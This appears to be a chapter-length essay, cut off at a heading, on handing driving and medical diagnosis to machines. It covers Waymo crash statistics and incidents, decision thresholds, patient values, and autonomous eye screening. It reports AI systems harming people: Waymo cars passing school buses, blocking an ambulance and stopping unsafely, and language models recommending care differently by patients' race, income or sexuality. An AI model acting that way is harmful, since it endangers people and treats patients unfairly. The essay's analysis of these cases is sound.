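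Active inference is the neuroscience theory that people act to keep their experience close to what they expect and prefer. The simulated driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it grows, so it misses small changes far away. It predicts several paths the vehicle might take, and at first gives more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. As its current plan starts to look worse, a measure of surprise builds up, and the driver makes a new plan once this measure crosses a threshold. It chooses among a limited number of options by weighing collisions against goals such as keeping its speed, staying in its lane and not braking harshly, which are much the same trade-offs as in a motion planner's cost function.

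Schumann and colleagues tested the model against people in driving simulators. In one experiment, an oncoming car steered into the participant's lane. When it came at a medium angle, leaving no obvious escape, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. When the researchers had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%.

If a driverless car only has to match a careful person, a crash in this situation is excusable. But more computation would have prevented many of the crashes, and a car's computer need not share a person's limits. Someone who thinks a car should do whatever it reasonably can to avoid a crash would want a higher standard than any model of a human driver provides.

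In the preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), Schumann and colleagues tested whether the model behaves as people do, crashes included. Waymo describes it as a benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver, which adds a judgement about how people ought to drive that the experiments did not test. Four of the seven researchers worked for Waymo, and according to the preprint, the company also funded part of the work at Delft. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can check the model.

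### How many miles would be enough

Deaths are the most serious harm to compare and the hardest, because they are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. The confidence C that the cars are at least as safe as the benchmark is then

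C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R is 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

In other words, cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in tests. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents for lawyers, dates the first fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo to 19 January 2025, in San Francisco. Even with no deaths, the formula would give 94.8% confidence for that mileage, just short of the target.

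The national rate is also a poor match because it covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles and lorries, while Waymo's figures come from five urban areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, provides a closer benchmark. Human drivers in and around four of Waymo's cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate of 1.09 partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car.

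Kalra and Paddock also gave a formula for cars that have been involved in some deaths. The table uses it to show how many million miles the cars would need to drive for 95% confidence on each benchmark. The first benchmark counts deaths, so the figures in its column are calculated with one death per crash.

| Fatal crashes so far | National benchmark (1.09) | City benchmark (2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 | 136 |
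| 1 | 435 | 215 |
| 2 | 578 | 286 |
| 3 | 711 | 352 |

With one fatal crash, 271.3 million miles would be enough on the city benchmark but far too few on the national one. With two, they would be slightly too few even on the city benchmark. A single crash can therefore change the result, even one in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposed a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes, because the bell curve used in several well-known estimates is inaccurate for such small numbers.

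Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars that really were 20% less deadly than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

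Somebody has to allow driverless cars onto the roads before anyone knows how deadly they are, which puts at risk pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part. Kalra and Paddock point out that delaying a safer technology also leaves people at risk from human drivers. Statistics can show how likely a given rule is to allow dangerous cars or delay safer ones, but how much proof to demand depends on how bad people think each mistake would be.

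### Waymo's figures and an outside check

Injuries are common enough to give clearer results. Waymo reports that, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government and that other researchers can examine.

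The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that the benchmark predicts. Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so the true number could be higher, though it would have to be several times higher to put the conclusion in doubt.

Waymo treats these figures as confirmation after the fact. To decide whether its software is ready, it uses a separate set of methods that it calls a safety case. A good crash record is therefore evidence that past decisions to release the software turned out well, but it doesn't show how much risk the company was willing to accept when it made them.

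The IIHS study, a preprint from July 2026, is a useful outside check. Until 2025, companies had to report almost any contact involving a driverless car, including scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' level 4 cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymos operating without a driver, which had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024.

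That makes 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, or 68% fewer. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there in about 555,000 miles. With one crash instead of two, its rate would have been 48% lower than that of human drivers.

The results for cyclists are similarly uncertain. Waymo's cars were in three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate per mile 1.19 times that of human drivers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. On this evidence, Waymo passes the average-driver test, but it is unclear whether it passes the expert group's test. Waymo's later figures are more favourable, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists where the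 benchmark predicts 65, and reductions of 93% for pedestrians and 82% for motorcyclists.

### Criticisms of the comparison

The two studies use very different human benchmarks. The table shows crashes involving an injury per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars, by Waymo's count | Human drivers, by Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, by the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
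| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for the human crash rate is more than five times the IIHS one. Waymo raises its benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and adjusts it for the streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS benchmark, by Teoh and colleagues, has neither adjustment, and its San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but they make a large difference to the result.

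They don't account for the whole advantage, however. Waymo's injury count is broad, because it includes any injury that someone alleges, so comparing it with the much lower IIHS benchmark is a demanding check. Even on that comparison, Waymo's cars had between 47% and 63% fewer injury crashes in each of the four cities. The check is only rough, because the periods differ.

Another criticism is that Waymo's cars are newer than the average car. Kalra and Paddock attributed much of the long decline in American road deaths to better vehicle design, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from its cars rather than its software. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of Waymo's insurance claims with those of the latest human-driven vehicles, and say their own results are consistent with it. Waymo published that comparison itself, so an independent one would be useful.

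Nearly half the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues say it may be reasonable to count this as a benefit, but that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse that benefit.

The federal data have other weaknesses. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. The study found 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, Waymo's former rival, but could not determine whether that was many or few. Companies also redact their crash descriptions, sometimes completely. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the data system cannot keep track of a large expansion. The results therefore support trusting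 Waymo's cars in the places where they have driven, but they are not evidence that other companies' cars are safe.

### What went wrong in the serious cases

Crash rates also don't show whether a car failed to see something, broke a rule or made a poor moral choice. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, in 24 someone hit it from another direction, and in two nothing touched it. Responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four. The newsletter's earlier review, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, attributed 37 of 41 crashes mostly or entirely to other drivers.

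These reviews rely heavily on Waymo's own descriptions. A car can also contribute to being hit from behind, since a stop without an obvious reason is hard for other drivers to predict. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Understanding AI concluded that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. Stopping is a sensible default on a quiet street, but on a freeway it endangers the drivers behind. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

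In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In 2023 a Cruise car made the opposite mistake, moving when it should have stayed put. Another vehicle threw a woman into its path, and after stopping on top of her it pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. The exceptions are the hard part of a rule to stay put after a collision, as they are with the care robot's rule about calling for help. An exception for someone trapped under a wheel is useless unless the car can detect that person.

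In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, and that a person could not have braked as quickly. If so, it did better than an attentive driver would have done at the same speed. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly, because although the limit there was 25 mph, a 15 mph school zone began about 40 feet away.

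A planner's designers make this choice between delay and danger in advance, and the child's safety may have depended on it more than on anything the car did in the last second. They don't need a theory of whom to sacrifice to make it. A designer who thinks children near a school deserve extra caution can program the car to slow down there, which would be enough to make it an implicit ethical agent.

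Other failures involved rules that nobody disputes. Austin's school district recorded more than 20 violations by Waymos around school buses, and Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to correct the software. The Verge Today, a news site, reported further incidents after the recall. In one Austin case, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, so having a person available to advise the car does not guarantee a better decision.

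The Verge Today also describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Everyone agrees that cars should let ambulances through, so the car probably failed to recognize the situation or to find a way out of it. A delay like this could lead to a death without any collision, and the federal crash data would rarely record it. A regulator who judges cars only by their crashes is therefore making a moral choice, perhaps without noticing, to leave such harms out of the safety standard.

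### Whether ethics is what holds driving back

Premise 2 of the argument for delegation is that machines' poor handling of moral choices, or people's distrust of it, stops people from handing over tasks like driving. Waymo's record is strong evidence against the first explanation. Its cars already drive without anyone at the wheel in several cities, although nobody has solved the tunnel problem. None of the 78 crashes, as the review describes them, required the car to choose a victim. The clearest failures were in recognizing unusual situations, obeying settled rules and stopping in safe places.

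CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and that the company then suspended freeway driving everywhere. The taxis could still drive on other roads, which is hard to explain if the main worry is whether a machine can reason morally.

The second half of the premise, about distrust, has slightly more support. Teoh and colleagues say that two crashes, the Cruise crash and one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to damage public confidence and end whole programmes. Federal regulators also took action against Cruise for not fully reporting what happened. People may well have had moral reasons for losing trust, but those reasons concerned the injuries and the company's honesty, and a car that could justify its choices by citing a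 principle would not have addressed either.

The record does not refute premise 1, because ethics still matters to how these cars drive, as the speed near the Santa Monica school shows. The record suggests that the most useful moral improvements are decisions for designers and regulators about speed, stopping and which harms to count. The evidence comes mostly from one company, in places that have allowed its cars. Elsewhere, distrust of machines' ethics could still be one reason driverless cars are not allowed, and crash records cannot show whether it is.

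## The value judgements inside a medical diagnosis

Diagnostic software usually starts with a factual estimate, such as the probability that a patient has cancer. Someone then has to decide whether this is high enough to justify a biopsy. The decision depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer compared with putting a healthy person through the procedure, so even a program with perfect estimates needs a value judgement before it can act. The ambulance program that Rosas discussed would also need a rule for how probable a heart attack has to be before an ambulance leaves.

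### From a probability to a decision

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Software that estimates the probability of disease also needs a decision threshold, the probability above which it refers or treats a patient. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because the software flags more people, both sick and healthy.

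The best threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed case. These costs include pain, anxiety and lost years of life as well as money. Referring the patient is a mistake only if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending her home is a mistake only if she is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Referral is the better choice when

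p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for referring a patient is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If it is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. A patient with a 10% chance of disease is referred under the first threshold and sent home under the second, even though everyone agrees on how likely she is to be ill.

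The same formula can be used to work out the value judgement behind any threshold already in use. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. This is a threshold of 10%, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A company that sets its software's threshold to 10% makes the same judgement, even if it chose the number for some other reason.

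A threshold that suits one use of a program may not suit another, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* describes a model for breast cell samples whose false alarms lead to an expert review or a confirmatory tissue test. The paper focuses on thresholds from 5% to 30%, which treat a missed cancer as between 19 and about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary review or test. If a false alarm led directly to surgery, a 5% threshold would be much harder to defend.

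### Why accuracy does not settle the threshold

The table applies three rules to an invented group of 1,000 people, 50 of whom are ill. The last two columns give the total harm from mistakes, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Rule | Cases missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts as 19 | Cost if a miss counts as 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer above 5% | 2 | 132 | 96% | 86.1% | 86.6% | 170 | 140 |
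| Refer above 20% | 10 | 60 | 80% | 93.7% | 93.0% | 250 | 100 |
| Refer nobody | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 95.0% | 950 | 200 |

Accuracy, the share of all patients the rule gets right, is highest when the software refers nobody and misses every case. It counts a missed case and an unnecessary referral equally, a value judgement that few patients would share. In the cost columns, the 5% threshold does best if a miss counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals, and the 20% threshold does best if it counts as much as 4.

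Medical researchers often make this comparison with a measure called net benefit, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives as

Net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients and p_t is the threshold. For someone whose threshold is 5%, the first rule in the table has a net benefit of 0.041 and the second 0.037. For someone whose threshold is 20%, the figures are 0.015 and 0.025. Neither rule is better for everyone.

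*Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* used patient data to compare a prostate cancer model with a fixed cut-off on a standard measure. With a threshold of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional significant cancers. With a threshold of 30%, it avoided 65 but missed six more cancers. Raising the threshold therefore spared about 15 more men an unnecessary biopsy but missed six cancers, a trade-off of 2.5 unnecessary biopsies avoided for each cancer missed. The paper suggests that a higher threshold may suit patients who especially want to avoid a biopsy or have a limited life expectancy, and warns against treating any of its thresholds as universal.

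Patients have good reasons to disagree about how much risk of a missed cancer to accept. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, and finding one (known as overdiagnosis) can lead to treatment that does only harm. An old man with a serious heart condition may reasonably worry about that more than about a missed cancer, while a younger man with children may accept several needless biopsies to avoid a miss. Better software would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it would still need a threshold for patients whose results are uncertain.

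### Asking the patient

In diagnosis, unlike in an unavoidable crash, there is usually time to ask the person affected. The patient's answer also has more authority than the passenger's in the tunnel problem, because a patient who chooses a high threshold mostly puts herself at risk. This is less true when the disease is contagious or when one patient's scan delays another's. Some emergencies leave no time to ask, and some patients cannot answer, which raises the separate question of who should decide for them.

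Software can respect the patient's answer in two ways. It can show the probability to her and her doctor and let them choose the threshold, or it can ask about her values in advance and adjust its recommendation. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to measure such values. In one, the standard gamble, a person chooses between living for some years in poor health and a gamble that offers the same number of years in normal health but risks immediate death. The interviewer varies the odds until she has no preference. If that happens at a 90% chance of success, living in poor health has a value of 0.9 to her, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for normal health.

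These interviews take time, and the answers can change with how the questions are worded. Researchers often use averages from population surveys instead, but an average may not fit a particular patient. A program would also need a sensible default for people who have no settled view about biopsies and false alarms.

In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) argued that medical AI should adapt to each patient's values. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survived without disease. Some people would give up some of that time to avoid side effects, so the ranking could put the wrong treatment first for them. Worse, patients and their doctors might not notice that the ranking depended on a value judgement. McDougall accepted that they could still discuss the list, but thought the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start.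 She called this "value-flexible" design, and hoped it would prompt doctors and patients to discuss the goals of treatment, which they often don't do now.

Watson recommended treatments, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* regards this kind of paternalism as a problem more for treatment advice than for diagnosis. That distinction is reasonable if the software only estimates a probability. But if the software also uses that probability to decide whether to refer a patient, its decision depends on a judgement about how to weigh one harm to the patient against another, as Watson's recommendations did.

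In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci accused McDougall of confusing AI with machine learning, but a ranking that ignores the patient's values is a problem whatever the technology is called. He also thought machine learning could take account of individual values better than overworked oncologists could. If so, that is a reason to build the systems McDougall wanted. She replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she saw opportunities in them as well as risks.

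Di Nucci's more serious objection was that advice is different from a decision. He argued that patients should take part in the decision, but that including their preferences in the calculation may make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This is a good reason to show doctors the probabilities separately from any recommendation. But Watson's ranking wasn't purely medical either, since it assumed that longer survival was better whatever the side effects. Di Nucci's objection also applies only to decision support, because if a hospital delegates the decision itself, there is no later conversation in which the patient can bring in her values.

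Matching the software's goal to the patient's may not be enough. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a hypothetical patient, Alice, who would accept severe discomfort to live long enough to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her best. A program trained to maximize years of life might still recommend palliative care, perhaps because it estimates that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth. Without an explanation, Bob cannot tell whether the recommendation reflects something he missed or fails to account for what Alice cares about. The paper concludes that patients need a justification that they and their doctors can question.

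Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, proposed testing some of these claims by comparing patients treated with and without a system like Watson, to see whether it makes their choices fit their values better or worse. Researchers who study decision aids for patients already measure this as value-congruence, which is how well a patient's choice fits what she says matters to her.

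### Whether language models respond to patients' values

Patients can tell a language model what they want in ordinary words, which may be an easy way to get value-flexible advice. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with one cancer case and one cardiology case. Each of four models received each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with one, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

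| Model | Average rating with no stated preference | Average change, as a share of the maximum | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27.4% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 17.7% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13.0% | 62.5% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Basu thinks this could give false reassurance, because the recommendations changed much less than the acknowledgements implied. The paper's text reports a change of only 3% to 7% of the maximum, but its index gives the larger figures in the table. There is no agreed figure for how much a recommendation should change, since some treatments are right for nearly everyone. A small change may therefore be reasonable, but a failure to change in the expected direction is harder to excuse.

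Basu also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions on the cardiology case. Telling it to score each treatment against the patient's values raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, but that difference could easily be chance. Telling it to list the patient's values first did not help. The study is a pilot, with two cases, one run of each, and ratings supplied by the models themselves.

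Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, ran a larger test, giving 12 models and 25 American doctors 50 dilemmas. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable answers, such as whether or not to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. Labels on each case showed which answer promoted or violated autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Doctors had reviewed every case and revised the labels in 36% of them. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each doctor or model gave to each value.

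The doctors often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same answer. Each model answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors. One doctor asked ten times might be just as consistent, so consistency is not a defect in itself. It becomes a concern when a hospital uses one model for everyone, because the same priorities are then applied to every patient, who would otherwise see doctors with different views.

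Eight of the models had priorities within the range of the individual doctors. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the doctors as a group. These percentages are less certain than they look, because the highest-ranked value changed for half of the models when eight doctors relabelled the cases. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still among the furthest from the doctors.

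Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the cases for three of the models. Changing only the wording of a case reversed fewer than 9% of decisions, while reversing the values in it, including what was at stake for the patient, reversed 23%. The models therefore responded to more than wording. These tests, like Basu's, used written cases, so they cannot show whether real patients would get care that suited them better.

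### What the software learns to predict

Before anyone chooses a threshold, a developer has to choose what the software will predict. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex conditions. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains that Black patients tended to cost less because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

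*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* attributes disparities affecting tens of millions of patients to the use of cost as a measure of need, which it calls label bias. An algorithm could predict costs perfectly and still have this fault. Patient-specific thresholds would not correct it, because the scores measured cost instead of need.

Choosing the inputs can also involve a value judgement. Yu and colleagues describe the standard equation for estimating kidney function, which helps determine who can join the transplant waiting list. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate if the patient was Black, because this made it more accurate in the data. Hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay transplants for Black patients and that it treated race as a biological fact. A national task force then recommended a new equation without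 race, to balance accuracy against fairness.

### Errors that differ between groups

Software designed to predict the right outcome can still be wrong more often about some patients. Suppose a program refers patients whose estimated risk is above 5%, but it learned from few patients in one group and estimates their risk at half its true level. The program then refers patients in that group only if their true risk is above 10%. For them, the hospital is treating a missed case as only nine times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 19 times as it believes.

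Some of the problem remains even when the probabilities are correct. If a disease is more common in one group than another, a single risk threshold will usually miss a larger share of cases in one of them. A hospital could use different thresholds to miss the same share in each, but then two people with the same risk could be treated differently because of their group. Choosing between these kinds of equality would still require a moral judgement if the hospital had more data.

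Language models can also treat patients differently because of facts unrelated to their illness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social description but kept the clinical details the same. They collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

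More care is not always better, since an unneeded invasive procedure can only harm the patient. The pattern also varies between models and tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that one of them, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that such biases were widespread but that changes to prompts and training methods showed promise in reducing them. A hospital would therefore have to test its chosen model on the specific task it planned to delegate.

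### When to call a doctor

A diagnostic program can also abstain and pass the case to a doctor. Suppose again that a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed case a loss of 19, and that a doctor's review has a loss of 0.5 and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, sending her home has an expected loss of 19p, which is less than 0.5 when p is below 2.6%. Referring her without the doctor's review has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is less than 0.5 when p is above 50%. The program should pass the case to the doctor when p is between 2.6% and 50%.

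If doctors are scarce and a review costs more, the range narrows, and once a review costs 0.95 or more, the program should never call a doctor. Real doctors also make mistakes, which narrows the range further. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes a similar pair of thresholds for medical tests. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between, where the test is worth its risks.

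This calculation assumes that the program's probability is right. The program should also abstain when a patient is unlike those it learned from, or when the choice depends on values that nobody has asked her about. The language models in Chandak and colleagues' study rarely abstained. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, ten models still recommended one of the two options in about 99% of their answers. This may be partly because the cases were written to make deferral difficult. Even so, a hospital that wants a language model to call a doctor in such cases should not assume it will do so unprompted.

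### What to tell the patient

A patient can object to a threshold only if she knows it exists. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal for labels, similar in purpose to food labels, that would show how a system behaves on a set of cases involving values. A label could show, for example, that a model's choices matched those of most insurers but not those of most patients. A single overall score might mislead by hiding differences between specialties. In Basu's study, GPT-5.2's recommendations were more aggressive in cardiology (4.0) than in cancer care (3.0).

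Labels would mainly help hospitals choose software. A patient needs to know her own estimated risk, how uncertain it is, the threshold, and what would happen on either side of it. Patients the program clears may need this information most, because they may hear only that they need no further tests, while those it refers will soon meet a doctor who can explain the result and ask what they want. If a patient with a 4% risk hears only that she needs no further tests, but would have wanted a biopsy at 3%, she has no way of knowing that the program's threshold was higher than hers.

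## How much diagnostic work has been handed to machines

Hospitals use a lot of diagnostic software but delegate very little to it. Sectra (2026), a Swedish medical imaging company, says that most AI in radiology is decision support, which flags findings or suggests measurements for a radiologist to check. The exceptions have narrow tasks. The table lists five systems, starting with the most autonomous.

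| System | What the machine decides | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore (eye screening) | Whether a patient with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist | Take the photographs and examine the patients it refers |
| ChestLink (chest X-rays) | Whether an X-ray is normal, where the law allows this | Read all the other X-rays |
| Doctronic (prescription renewals in Utah) | Whether to renew a prescription, once the trial phase ends | Review every renewal during the trial phase |
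| The software in Sweden's MASAI trial (mammograms) | Whether one radiologist or two should read a scan | Read every scan and decide whom to call back |
| AMIE (diagnostic conversation) | What to ask a patient and which diagnoses to suggest | Examine, diagnose and treat the patient |

### Eye screening in primary care

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

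LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, screens for diabetic retinopathy in primary care clinics. A member of staff photographs the patient's retinas, and the software checks that the pictures are clear enough and looks for signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, it then recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening her again in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the pictures, so the diagnosis is delegated to the software.

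*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The researchers then compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had wider, three-dimensional photographs taken by experts and scans of retinal thickness. They could make the comparison for 819 of the 900 people enrolled. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

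Before the trial began, the researchers set targets of 85% and 82.5% after discussing them with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. People therefore made the value judgement about missed cases and false alarms, and the software only had to meet the targets.

Missing data weaken the finding a little. The reading centre did not complete a grading for 40 people, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target. The software also rejected the pictures of 33 other people, ten of whom had the disease, as too poor to judge, so a clinic should send such patients to a specialist. However, earlier studies found that ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The research team included at least one member from IDx, the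 software's maker.

A clinic can correct most of the software's mistakes. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so all but one of the patients it missed had less advanced disease. Their next screening was due in a year. A false alarm leads to an appointment with a specialist, who can rule the disease out. Delegating this decision is therefore less risky than delegating one that leads straight to treatment.

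In April 2018 the FDA authorized the system, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had allowed in any field of medicine. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits the software to adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. It also states that patients should not rely on the software to detect any other disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. A patient with a negative result may wrongly conclude that her eyes are healthy.

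### Why authorization did not lead to wide use

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the system's maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it. The maker accepts liability by contract for the software's errors. Rival systems have followed, including EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reported three studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients.

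American doctors have had a billing code for AI-based retinal screening since 2021. Yet *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a review, cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the insurance records of nearly 16 million privately insured American adults for about a dozen kinds of paid AI services. They found 14,133 services from 2018 to 2023, of which 10,575 were a heart scan analysis. All the other kinds, including retinal screening, totaled 3,558, which is tiny even though some clinics may use the software without billing for it separately.

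This is a missed opportunity, because the realistic alternative for many patients is no examination. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* describes a rise in screening rates among young people with diabetes, from 49% to 95%, after clinics introduced autonomous AI. In a randomized trial, only 22% of the young patients whom doctors told to arrange an eye exam had one. Patients in the other group had the exam during a clinic visit and got the result in ten minutes.

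A test with 87% sensitivity that reaches 95% of patients would find about 83% of all cases, while a perfect examination that reaches 49% of patients would find 49%. This assumes that patients who turn up are no more likely to be ill than those who don't. Comparing the software's accuracy with a specialist's leaves out this benefit.

### Normal chest X-rays

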